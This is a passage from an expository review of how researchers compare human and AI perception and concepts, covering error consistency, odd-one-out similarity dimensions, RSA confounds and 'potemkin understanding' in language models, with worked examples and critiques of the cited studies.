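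### A difficulty scale based on people

Silhouettes are one manipulation among many, and it is hard to compare results across them. Blur, noise and low contrast each have their own settings, and there is no obvious way to say how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use people's accuracy as the common unit. They convert each accuracy *a* to a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches out differences near 100%, and define the difficulty of a distortion as

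$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the mean logits for distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. In their data, undistorted images have a mean logit of 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that brought everyone down to 70% would score (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6. At 50%, the score would be about −7.6.

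They calculated this score for each setting of most of the distortions in model-vs-human, and fitted a mixture of four bell curves to the results. This gave four regimes, called reference, near, far and extreme. In the reference regime, images are almost as easy as undistorted ones. In the extreme regime, people do no better than chance, so Xu and colleagues leave it out of the comparison with models. That seems right, because systems that can't see anything in an image have no strategies to compare. The far regime is the least well defined, because few settings fall into it.

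They also use a second measure, misclassification agreement, which covers only the images that both systems got wrong and looks at whether they chose the same wrong label. It has the same form as κ:

$$MA = \frac{\tilde{p}_o - \tilde{p}_e}{1 - \tilde{p}_e},$$

where $\tilde{p}_o$ is the share of these images on which the two wrong labels match and $\tilde{p}_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each system uses each label. If a person and a model both fail on 40 images and give the same wrong label for 16, the observed share is 0.4. With an expected share of 0.1, the agreement is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33.

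The two measures can give different results. At low contrast, people mostly succeeded and failed on the same images, but when two people both failed on an image, they usually chose different labels. They probably saw almost nothing and guessed. κ alone would have made these failures look very similar.

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models: convolutional networks, image transformers, and vision-language models such as CLIP. They averaged κ and misclassification agreement for each model and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. In the results section, vision-language models and convolutional networks both ranked significantly above transformers in the near regime. In the far regime, vision-language models and transformers both ranked significantly above convolutional networks. The abstract gives the same order for convolutional networks and transformers, but the introduction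 reverses it in both regimes.

Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on fine texture, which survives mild distortion but not severe distortion. This fits the pattern, but so does unequal accuracy, which limits how high κ can be. Under severe blur, people often recognised more images than the models did, and κ for convolutional networks was close to zero. Dividing by the human–human κ doesn't correct for this limit, because two people have similar accuracies and so their κ isn't limited to the same degree. One could test the texture explanation by comparing models with people only at settings where their accuracies match, even if the model's images are then less blurred.

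### Why only one study found models at the ceiling

In March, Xu and colleagues reported that no model approaches the human–human ceiling, but in August Athreya and Malladi found four that reached it. The simplest explanation is that the two studies tested different models. All four models at the ceiling are closed, and the March study included no closed models. Without the closed models, the highest κ in the August study is CLIP's 0.453, which is below the ceiling.

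But 0.453 is still 93% of the ceiling, which most people would call approaching it, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference between the results. The tests also differed. The March study averaged over many distortions and does not list silhouettes among them. Its score also includes misclassification agreement, so to score well a model had to fail on the same images as people and pick the same wrong labels. Its encoders were also used without a classifier fitted to examples of the distorted images.

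The two findings are therefore compatible. Testing closed models on blurred or noisy photographs, where far more than 80 images are available, would settle the matter, but neither study did this.

### Images that are hard for everyone

Suppose now that a model reaches the ceiling on thousands of images. It could still have a different strategy, because some images are hard for almost any system. Athreya and Malladi make the role of difficulty explicit by rewriting κ as

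$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - c_{exp}},$$

where *m* is 1 for the images that the model got right and 0 for the others, and *p* is the share of people who got each image right. In other words, κ is high when the model succeeds on the images that most people find easy and fails on those that most people find hard.

Suppose half the images in a test are clear and half show an object mostly hidden behind a wall. A person who goes by shape and a network that goes by texture both recognise every clear image, and each gets half of the hidden ones right, independently of the other. Both have an accuracy of 75%, so the expected overlap is 0.625. The observed overlap is 100% on the clear images and 50% on the hidden ones, or 0.75 overall. κ is therefore 0.125/0.375 = 0.33, the same as between two people on the cue-conflict images, although the person and the network have only their difficulty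 with hidden objects in common.

One reason not to pool mild and severe distortions is that both systems would do well on the mild ones and badly on the severe ones, which would raise κ by itself. Model-vs-human avoids this by calculating κ separately for each setting and then averaging, but images with the same setting still differ in difficulty. A useful check would be to calculate κ between people and several systems known to work differently from them, and see how far the model's κ with people exceeds those values. Misclassification agreement also helps, since a hidden object makes everyone fail but doesn't push them all towards the same wrong label. However, systems that work differently can still make the same error, as they might if a silhouette of a bear happens to look like a dog.

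Models and people may also find different things difficult. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compares them on physical reasoning about videos and reports a correlation of only 0.38 between what the two find difficult. On the videos that fewer than half of people got right, people averaged 30.7% and the model V-JEPA2 got 50.4%. The researchers selected these videos because people fail on them, so any system that makes different mistakes would look good by comparison. V-JEPA2 was also close to chance on them. The paper therefore interprets the gap as a sign that the model and people find different videos difficult, not that the model reasons better.

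### Raising κ by blurring the images

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that κ can change without any change in what a model has learned. The team started with Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier. Imagen had the highest published κ on model-vs-human, 0.31, and some researchers thought this was because it had learned to generate images and not just to label them. That explanation would have been interesting for theories of human vision, since it is an open question whether the brain also relies on a generative model.

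Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. They shrank the images in the same way for a version of CLIP, which does not generate anything, and its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the images instead raised it to 0.37, well above Imagen's. They didn't retrain the network, so its parameters and learned features were unchanged. The 0.37 may be slightly too high, because they chose the amount of blur that worked best on the benchmark itself.

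Blurring probably works because it makes the model's input more like a person's. The eye and early visual processing also filter out fine detail, particularly when an image is visible for only 200 milliseconds, and the blur that gave the highest κ was close to the one that best approximates this human filter. Part of the apparent difference in how people and networks recognise objects therefore came from how much detail their input contained.

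Wolff and colleagues found that CLIP followed shape over texture more often as they increased the blur, so one could argue that blur made its strategy more human. But CLIP uses this strategy when fine detail is missing, and that is weak evidence of what it does with a sharp photograph, which is what most users would give it.

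## Comparing judgements of similarity between objects

Error consistency only works for questions that have a right answer. There is no right answer to whether a candelabra is more like a knife or a table, but people's answers still reflect how they group things. The odd-one-out task collects such answers by showing a person three objects and asking which is least like the other two. Models can do the same task, so researchers can count how often a model's choices match people's. They can also look for the properties behind the choices, since people and models may make the same choice based on different properties.

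### The THINGS collection

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 online workers. For each choice, a worker saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions asked workers to concentrate on the objects but did not define similarity. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, someone could pick the candelabra because it isn't an animal, because it has no fur or because nobody keeps one as a pet, but the data record only the choice.

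The third object sets the context. A cat and a dog go together when the third object is a candelabra, but if it is a wolf, the dog probably goes with the wolf. Averaging over many third objects gives a general measure of how similar two objects seem.

The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the workers judged less than half a percent of them. Nearly every triplet in the main dataset was therefore judged only once, although each pair of objects appeared together about eight times on average.

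### Reading a model's choice

For an image network, researchers usually take the activations for each photograph at a layer near the output and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair. The object outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. Suppose a layer had only two units, with activations of (4, 1) for the cat, (3, 2) for the dog and (0, 5) for the candelabra. The cosine similarity would be 0.94 for cat and dog, 0.55 for dog and candelabra, and 0.24 for cat and candelabra, so the candelabra would be the odd one out.

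Some studies use the dot product instead, which also depends on how strong the activations are. In this example the dot products are 14, 10 and 5, which gives the same choice. But if the candelabra's activations were twice as strong, the dog and the candelabra would have the highest dot product, 20, and the cat would become the odd one out. The network's "judgement" depends partly on which similarity measure researchers choose.

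A language model can also give its choice in words. Athreya and Malladi, whose silhouette test provided the recent κ values, showed models 500 THINGS triplets as numbered pictures and asked for the number of the odd one out. People's choice came first in 39% of these triplets, so always answering "1" would score 0.39, while random guessing would be expected to score 0.33. None of the seven open vision-language models scored above 0.39. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, uses a version of CLIP to process images but scored only 0.322, while choices read from the embeddings of a CLIP model scored 0.498. A low score for written answers may therefore mean that the model failed to use information it had.

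### Fitting dimensions to the choices

A list of choices does not show which properties people relied on. To find candidates, researchers give every object a weight on each of a number of dimensions and adjust the weights until they predict the choices well. If $y_i$ is the list of weights for object *i*, the probability that someone keeps *i* and *j* together and picks *k* as the odd one out is

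$$p(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{y_i \cdot y_j}}{e^{y_i \cdot y_j} + e^{y_i \cdot y_k} + e^{y_j \cdot y_k}}.$$

Suppose there are three dimensions that turn out to mean "animal", "metal" and "dining room". The cat has weights (1.5, 0, 0), the dog (1.4, 0, 0) and the candelabra (0, 1, 0.6). The dot product is 2.1 for cat and dog and 0 for the other two pairs, so the formula predicts that 80% of people will pick the candelabra. For a knife with weights (0, 1, 0.4), a table with (0, 0, 1.2) and the same candelabra, it predicts that 48% will pick the table, 29% the knife and 23% the candelabra. The formula can therefore represent disagreement between people as well as clear cases.

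In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) use a program that starts with 150 dimensions and random weights. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while pushing most weights towards zero because a typical object has only a few notable properties. It doesn't allow negative weights, so one property can't cancel out another, and it deletes dimensions that matter for fewer than five objects. People then name each remaining dimension by looking at the photographs with the highest weights on it.

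With a similar method, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions, including "colourful", "animal-related" and "dessert". These predicted 64.1% of the choices held back for testing. The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data, so it is not a count of the properties in people's minds. An earlier fit to fewer choices, 1.46 million, produced only 49 dimensions and predicted 64.6%. The extra data mostly split broad dimensions into narrower ones, which improved predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles on seven of eight separate datasets.

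The formula also assumes that an object's weights stay the same whatever else is on the screen. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. On a related task with different images, models that adjusted their similarities to the context matched 67% to 69% of human choices, compared with 59% or 60% for models with fixed similarities.

### Two ceilings that measure different things

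People often disagree about the odd one out, so no model can match every answer. Suppose 60% of people pick the table, 30% the knife and 10% the candelabra. A model's best answer is "table", which will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Averaging this best possible figure over many triplets gives the ceiling for predicting individual answers. Hebart and colleagues had many people answer the same triplets and report ceilings of 68.74% and 67.67% for two sets of triplets. Predictions from the 66 dimensions come within about four percentage points of those ceilings.

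Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, with only 16 to 20 other triplets in between. These people gave the same answer 86.34% of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, so the researchers treat this figure as an upper bound.

Athreya and Malladi use 0.863 as their ceiling and describe it as the consistency of people's most common choice, but in THINGS-data it measures how consistent individuals are with themselves. It can't be compared with 0.68, because 0.68 includes differences between people and 0.863 doesn't. A model that knows nothing about the person answering can't reach 0.86 on individual answers, even if it knows perfectly how people in general respond.

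Neither figure is the right ceiling if researchers score a model against the most common answer to each triplet, as Athreya and Malladi say they did. A model that always gave the most common answer would then score 100%. The best model in their test, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562. If the most common answer had 68% of the votes on every triplet and the other two split the rest evenly, GPT-5.5 would match only about 45% of individual answers. If the targets were instead single answers from individuals, the ceiling would be 0.68, and GPT-5.5 would be at 83% of it, not 65%. Comparing its score with those of older networks is therefore risky without checking what each was scored against.

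### Training mattered more than size

*Human alignment of neural network representations*, by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), is the best-known comparison of older image networks on this task. It used the 1.46 million choices available at the time and gives a ceiling of 67.22% for agreement with them. Across the networks, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people was only 0.099. Larger networks did not agree with people more than smaller ones did. Networks with different designs had similar scores if they shared a training objective, but versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives scored quite differently.

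SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn without labels, by making the activations for two versions of one photograph similar and those for different photographs dissimilar. They matched people's similarity judgements better than three networks that were not trained to make activations for different photographs dissimilar, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also checked whether a network contained the information needed to match human judgements but weighted it differently from people. They fitted a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink and mix the network's activations, to human choices and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. Agreement with people rose substantially. It also rose on two other datasets, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so the transformation had not just adapted to the odd-one-out task. But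 a score after fitting measures how well researchers can convert a network's activations into human similarity judgements, and the network itself may not use its activations that way.

After the transformation, the models trained on images with text, along with one very large image classifier, all scored between 60% and 61.5%. The image–text models scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data alone would not close the gap to the 64% reached by dimensions fitted to people's choices. Results also varied widely between concepts. Networks represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and royal objects poorly, especially if they had trained only on ImageNet.

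These results are for models from 2022. In the August 2026 test, ten of the 23 closed models scored higher than CLIP, the best of the image encoders. Size was still no better a predictor of score than before. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the closed models, scored 0.546, second only to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.392. With 500 triplets, the margin of error is about ±0.04, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest κ on silhouettes, scored only 0.404.

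### Same choices, different dimensions

Mahner and colleagues derived the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object. They then used the same method to fit dimensions to these choices and to the 4.7 million human choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, sorted them into semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), mixed and unclear. They agreed on about 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people. The network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, as did four other networks, although the visual bias was smaller in CLIP. An independent check with a text-based measure of meaning showed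 a similar pattern, so the result is less likely to come from the raters' own ideas.

Causal checks largely supported the names people had given the network's dimensions. Mahner and colleagues first fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the dimensions, so that they could calculate the weights for a new picture. They then used an image generator to search for pictures with the highest possible weight on one dimension, and these generally showed the property people had named. Changing an object's colour, shape or background also mostly raised or lowered the weights on the expected dimensions.

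These checks suggest that the names were reasonable, but not that the dimensions meant the same as the human ones. When Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the most similar one from the network, the highest correlations were about 0.80. On one animal dimension, the human weights were consistently high for animals, but the network's were very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Perhaps the network had learned a texture that often appears in photographs of animals.

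Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time from the fitted weights, recalculated the probability of each individual choice, and recorded which removal changed it most. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for the network. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people made the same choice for different reasons. For instance, a person might separate the candelabra from the cat and the dog because it isn't an animal, and a network might do so because it isn't furry. Given a hairless cat, a dog and a fur hat, that person would pick the hat as the odd one out, while the network would pick the cat.

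The removals were made in the fitted model, not in the network or in people's minds, so the conclusion depends on how well the dimensions describe each system. The task also matters, because people had time to recognise each object and think about its use, whereas VGG-16 had only learned to label photographs. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely on visual features when they first recognise an object. If so, the network might resemble an early stage of human vision more than the similarity judgements suggest, but it would still be a poor model of those judgements.

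### Object dimensions from language models

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) applies a similar approach to language models. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from the models, about as many as have been collected from people. They fitted 66 dimensions to the judgements, found that people could interpret the dimensions, and compared them with recordings of human brain activity.

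According to Xinhua (2025), the dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories. It also reports that the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, matched human choices better than the other models did. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' object representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

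The equal number of dimensions only weakly supports this, because the number depends on the amount of data. Before collecting most of their data, Hebart and colleagues predicted that 4.5 to 5 million choices would give about 66 dimensions. VGG-16 also had about as many dimensions as people did, though its dimensions were of a different kind. Matching the dimensions one by one, as Mahner and colleagues did, is more informative than counting them.

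It is also unclear what "naturally" implies. The models learned from text in which people often mention cats with dogs and knives with forks, so they could have picked up much of the human grouping from that text. The similarity is still real, but it raises the question of which parts of a concept text can supply. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by comparing how people and language models rate about 4,442 words. An earlier paper on the same number of words, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the paper links its gains to training on images. A model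 could therefore group objects much as people do and still lack part of what people know about them.

### Do the similarities hold across tasks?

If a person has a stable concept of a tortoise, it should show up in other tasks as well. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three tasks:

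- listing the features of each thing, and then checking which things have which features;
- choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third;
- rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

The human data for the feature task came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the data for the other two tasks came from American online workers. For each task, the researchers made a three-dimensional map that places similar things close together. They then rotated and scaled the maps to match each other as closely as possible and measured the fit, where 1 is perfect. For people, the fit was 0.96 between features and word choices, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between word choices and ratings. The structure of the human judgements was therefore similar across tasks, languages and populations.

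For GPT-3, the map built from the ratings captured less than half the variation in either of the other maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may lack a stable conceptual core, because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text.

The study's results support a narrower conclusion. GPT-3's maps from features and from word choices fitted each other at 0.72, equal to the lowest human value, and both fitted the human maps fairly well, at 0.69 to 0.89. Most of the incoherence came from the ratings, which fitted the human maps at only 0.14 to 0.51. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale. If so, the result shows a problem with how it gives ratings, not necessarily with its concepts. That problem would still matter to anyone who used such ratings to study a model.

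The human maps also pool several people's answers, which averages out individual inconsistencies, so the study doesn't show whether one person's answers would be equally coherent across the three tasks. Because half of the words were tools and half were animals, a system that only distinguished tools from animals could produce three maps that fit together well. Measuring coherence within the reptiles alone would be a harder test.

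Newer work on language models has found more favourable results, although it doesn't repeat the experiment. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined models' internal representations as they inferred concepts from context. These representations converged on a shared, context-independent structure that predicted human judgements well. But stable internal representations don't guarantee consistent answers. A direct test would be to run current models on all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks, with enough repetitions to separate inconsistency from random variation.

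### When different features vary together

Many of these comparisons use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the similarity tables of two systems. RSA can give a high score to two systems that respond to different properties if those properties vary together in the chosen objects.

Suppose system A registers only whether something is alive, and system B only how round its outline is:

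| Object | A: alive | B: roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Saw | 0 | 0.1 |

For each system, we take the difference between every pair of objects. A's differences are 0 for cat and dog, 0 for hammer and saw, and 1 for the four mixed pairs. B's are 0.1 for cat and dog, 0.1 for hammer and saw, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the mixed pairs. The correlation between the two lists is 0.98, although neither system has any information about the property the other uses.

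If we replace the dog with a snake (roundness 0.1) and the saw with a ball (roundness 1), system A still puts the two animals together, but system B puts the snake with the hammer and the cat with the ball. The correlation falls to −0.49, even though the systems haven't changed.

Adding more ordinary photographs doesn't necessarily solve this, because animals tend to be rounder and furrier than tools in any large collection. Researchers have to choose or make objects that separate these properties. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, the correlation between the tables for people and VGG-16 was 0.55. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the network had partly learned the human properties or had learned others that often accompany them. The cages and mesh on the animal dimension suggest that at least some of the agreement came from accompanying properties. The same caution applies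 to the correlations between language models and brain activity.

### The dispute over network models of vision

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) developed this objection into a general criticism in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Many researchers had called deep networks the best models of human vision because they classify photographs more accurately than other models and better predict people's errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues reply that the datasets used to show this don't test which features produce the good predictions, so a network could predict brain activity well while sharing very little with human vision. They want researchers to rely more on experiments that change one factor at a time to test a hypothesis, and argue that networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments in psychology.

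The article appeared with 29 commentaries. Golan, Taylor and colleagues reply that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so when one network fails, researchers can build another with different assumptions. They add that networks make predictions for any image, which most psychological theories can't do. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, object that the critics offer no better model. They would rather add new comparisons with people to a shared set of benchmarks. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos take a middle position, arguing that networks improve quickly, so today's failures may not last, and that a good model should both predict and explain.

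The replies defend building network models well, and a theory that makes no predictions about photographs can hardly replace one that does. But they don't refute the narrower point that a high score on ordinary photographs doesn't show which features produced it. Adding controlled experiments to the benchmarks would in effect concede this point, and seems the most promising way forward.

Mahner and colleagues changed the colour, shape and background of objects and checked the effect on the network's dimensions, but they did not test people in the same way. Giving people the same altered pictures in the odd-one-out task would show whether their choices change as the network's do.

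## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

Similarity judgements are only indirect evidence of a concept. Researchers can also ask a language model to define the concept and check the definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models usually define concepts correctly but often misapply them. For example, GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to write in it, it produced words that didn't rhyme. It then seemed to recognise that they didn't. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

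The argument applies to exams as well as definitions. Many tests of language models use questions from exams written for people, such as medical exams, and researchers often take a high score as evidence that the model understands the subject.

### Why a few questions can test a person

Mancoridis and colleagues start with the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all strings relevant to a concept. For haikus, these include possible definitions and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a person might have, right or wrong.

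There are countless possible ways to misunderstand haikus, but people have only a few of them. Someone who thinks that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that catch all the usual misunderstandings. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that does this:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

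Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways, and we ask whether each of three poems is a haiku:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| A person who expects 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| A person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model | Yes | No | Yes |

Only people with the correct interpretation reject the 5-8-5 poem, so that one question is a keystone. The model rejects it too, but accepts the 4-6-4 poem. It has answered the keystone question correctly without having the right concept, and the question about the 4-6-4 poem is a potemkin.

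If $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that a language model might have, keystones are valid tests for models when $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. Human exams can also work for models that misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, as long as the questions happen to catch those misunderstandings. For example, a model that accepted any poem with an eight-syllable middle line would have an interpretation that nobody in the table has, but it would accept the 5-8-5 poem and fail the exam. So the stronger claim by Mancoridis and colleagues, that human exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, doesn't follow. *Position* (2025) argues for replacing human tests with ones designed for AI, but the framework alone requires only checking whether models that pass go on to misapply the concept.

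The framework also assumes that each concept has one correct interpretation. According to *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), people differ markedly in how they define a concept and in what they think falls under it, and are largely unaware of these differences. The assumption is safe for "zero-sum game", which has a mathematical definition, but less safe for "catastrophizing".

### Defining and applying 32 concepts

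Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using 12 literary techniques, nine game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. They tested seven models: Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

The models then had to apply the concepts in three ways. In the classification task, they decided whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In the generation task, they wrote an example that met extra conditions. In the editing task, they changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

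The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share, because a model that guesses would get half of the questions right:

$$\text{rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy}).$$

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 means chance performance. The overall classification rate was 0.55, so the models got 27.5% of the questions wrong. The rates for generation and editing were both 0.40, but these are not doubled, so 40% of the answers were wrong.

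*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret. This criticism is fair for classification, but the post halves all three rates, which wrongly lowers the error rate for generation and editing from 40% to 20%.

The results also varied a lot by subject. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models and without doubling:

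| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were fairly good at recognising examples in game theory and bad at producing them, while the reverse was true for biases. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounts for 630 of the 791 answers. The differences between models are less certain. Claude-3.5 had a generation rate of 0.23 and GPT-4o had 0.38, but each figure has a standard error of almost 0.1, so the two models may be equally good.

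### Demanding tasks and debatable labels

Some failures may have little to do with the concept. Each generation prompt in the literary domain combined three random conditions, so it could ask for a paradox about gratitude that contains the word "nectar" and no pronouns. Someone who understands paradoxes could still include a pronoun by mistake.

The game-theory conditions were harder still. For "best response", the model had to invent a game in which one player chooses among three actions with given probabilities and a particular action is the other player's best reply. An economics student could define the concept correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. One condition was impossible to meet if taken literally. In a symmetric game, two players who choose the same action get the same payoff, but some prompts for symmetric games could demand that no number appear twice, even across players.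 This could affect at most seven of the 63 game-theory answers, so it explains only a small part of the 71% failure rate.

For biases, the classification task used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided the label. In one post, a man worried because his girlfriend was very private and never let him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism (assuming that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own). Experts could reasonably disagree, and a two-to-one vote counted as much as a unanimous one. Interpreting the models' 35% error rate would require knowing how often one psychologist agrees with the others (the human–human ceiling).

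The researchers graded the definitions and the literary examples that the models wrote or edited. Grading the definitions too generously or the literary examples too strictly would raise the potemkin rate. The researchers published their data, so others can regrade the answers. But they collected only one generated example per model and concept, so a model that failed might have succeeded with a different prompt or a second attempt.

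### People also misapply what they can define

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. To address the worry that people would fail too, they present examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The LessWrong critic objects that students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and that the study needed a human baseline. The critic guesses that people's error rate would be below 20 to 30%.

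There is good evidence that people misapply concepts they can define. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the psychologist Gary Lupyan showed that educated adults often deny that scalene triangles are triangles, and that some classify 798 as an odd number. They made these errors even without time pressure, and even when they could state the full definition. A sizeable minority also thought that 400 was more even than 798. Lupyan told the University of Wisconsin-Madison that some such errors may occur because our brains are poorly equipped for purely rule-based problems, though most people would put them down to carelessness.

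If a definition is a keystone, nobody who can define "odd number" should misclassify 798. When someone does call 798 odd, either the definition is not a keystone or the mistake is a slip that doesn't count as misunderstanding the concept. We should be willing to apply the same explanation to models, so if the person's mistake is a slip, some of the models' failures may be slips too.

This doesn't show that the gap is equally large in people. Most teachers would be surprised by a student who explained haikus correctly and then failed 40% of the time when asked to write one. But the phrase "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give" is too strong without data from people.

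Mancoridis and colleagues also considered the objection that one correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. They simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. Larger keystones improved this result only modestly.

Ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. If mistakes were independent, a model with 72.5% accuracy on every question would meet it only 4% of the time, and a person with 95% accuracy would fail it 40% of the time. The small improvement in later answers is more informative. If a model had mastered some concepts and badly misunderstood others, the extra questions would have filtered out the misunderstood ones, and its later answers would have improved a lot. The mistakes therefore seem to be spread across many concepts,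 which is a problem for anyone who wants to test a model with a handful of questions. However, slips and disputed labels could produce the same pattern.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that o3, Claude and Gemini stated for puzzles with the answers they gave. It also includes human data, but the experiment it came from recorded people's rules only when their answers were right. We therefore can't tell how often people found the right rule and still gave a wrong answer.

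### When a model disagrees with itself

A person who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will write a 5-8-5 poem and later call it a haiku, which is wrong but consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models' mistakes were consistent in this way. They asked nine models (the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, each model judged whether what it had written was an example of the concept.

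The incoherence score is the share of judgements that contradicted the model's original intention, again doubled so that 1 means chance performance. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. The scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. On game theory, Claude-3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That is possible, but a model could also have one stable concept and be bad at producing examples of it. A poet who knows the rules can write a line with an extra syllable and notice it only on rereading. GPT-4o's failed ABAB rhyme fits this second explanation, because the model defined the scheme correctly and later judged its own attempt correctly.

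Models trained to work through a problem before answering were more coherent, which also fits, because doing so gives them a chance to check a draft. DeepSeek-R1 had an incoherence score of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't work through problems by default. However, R1 did worse than V3 on the editing task, with a potemkin rate of 0.52 compared with 0.36, so a lack of checking can't explain all the failures.

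Incoherence is also a problem for the formal framework, which assigns each model a single function *f* with one value for each string. If a model's verdict on the same poem depends on whether it is writing or judging, no single *f* describes its behaviour, and it is unclear what it would mean for the model's interpretation to be correct. GPT-3's inconsistency across similarity tasks raises a related difficulty.

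### Letting models grade their own answers

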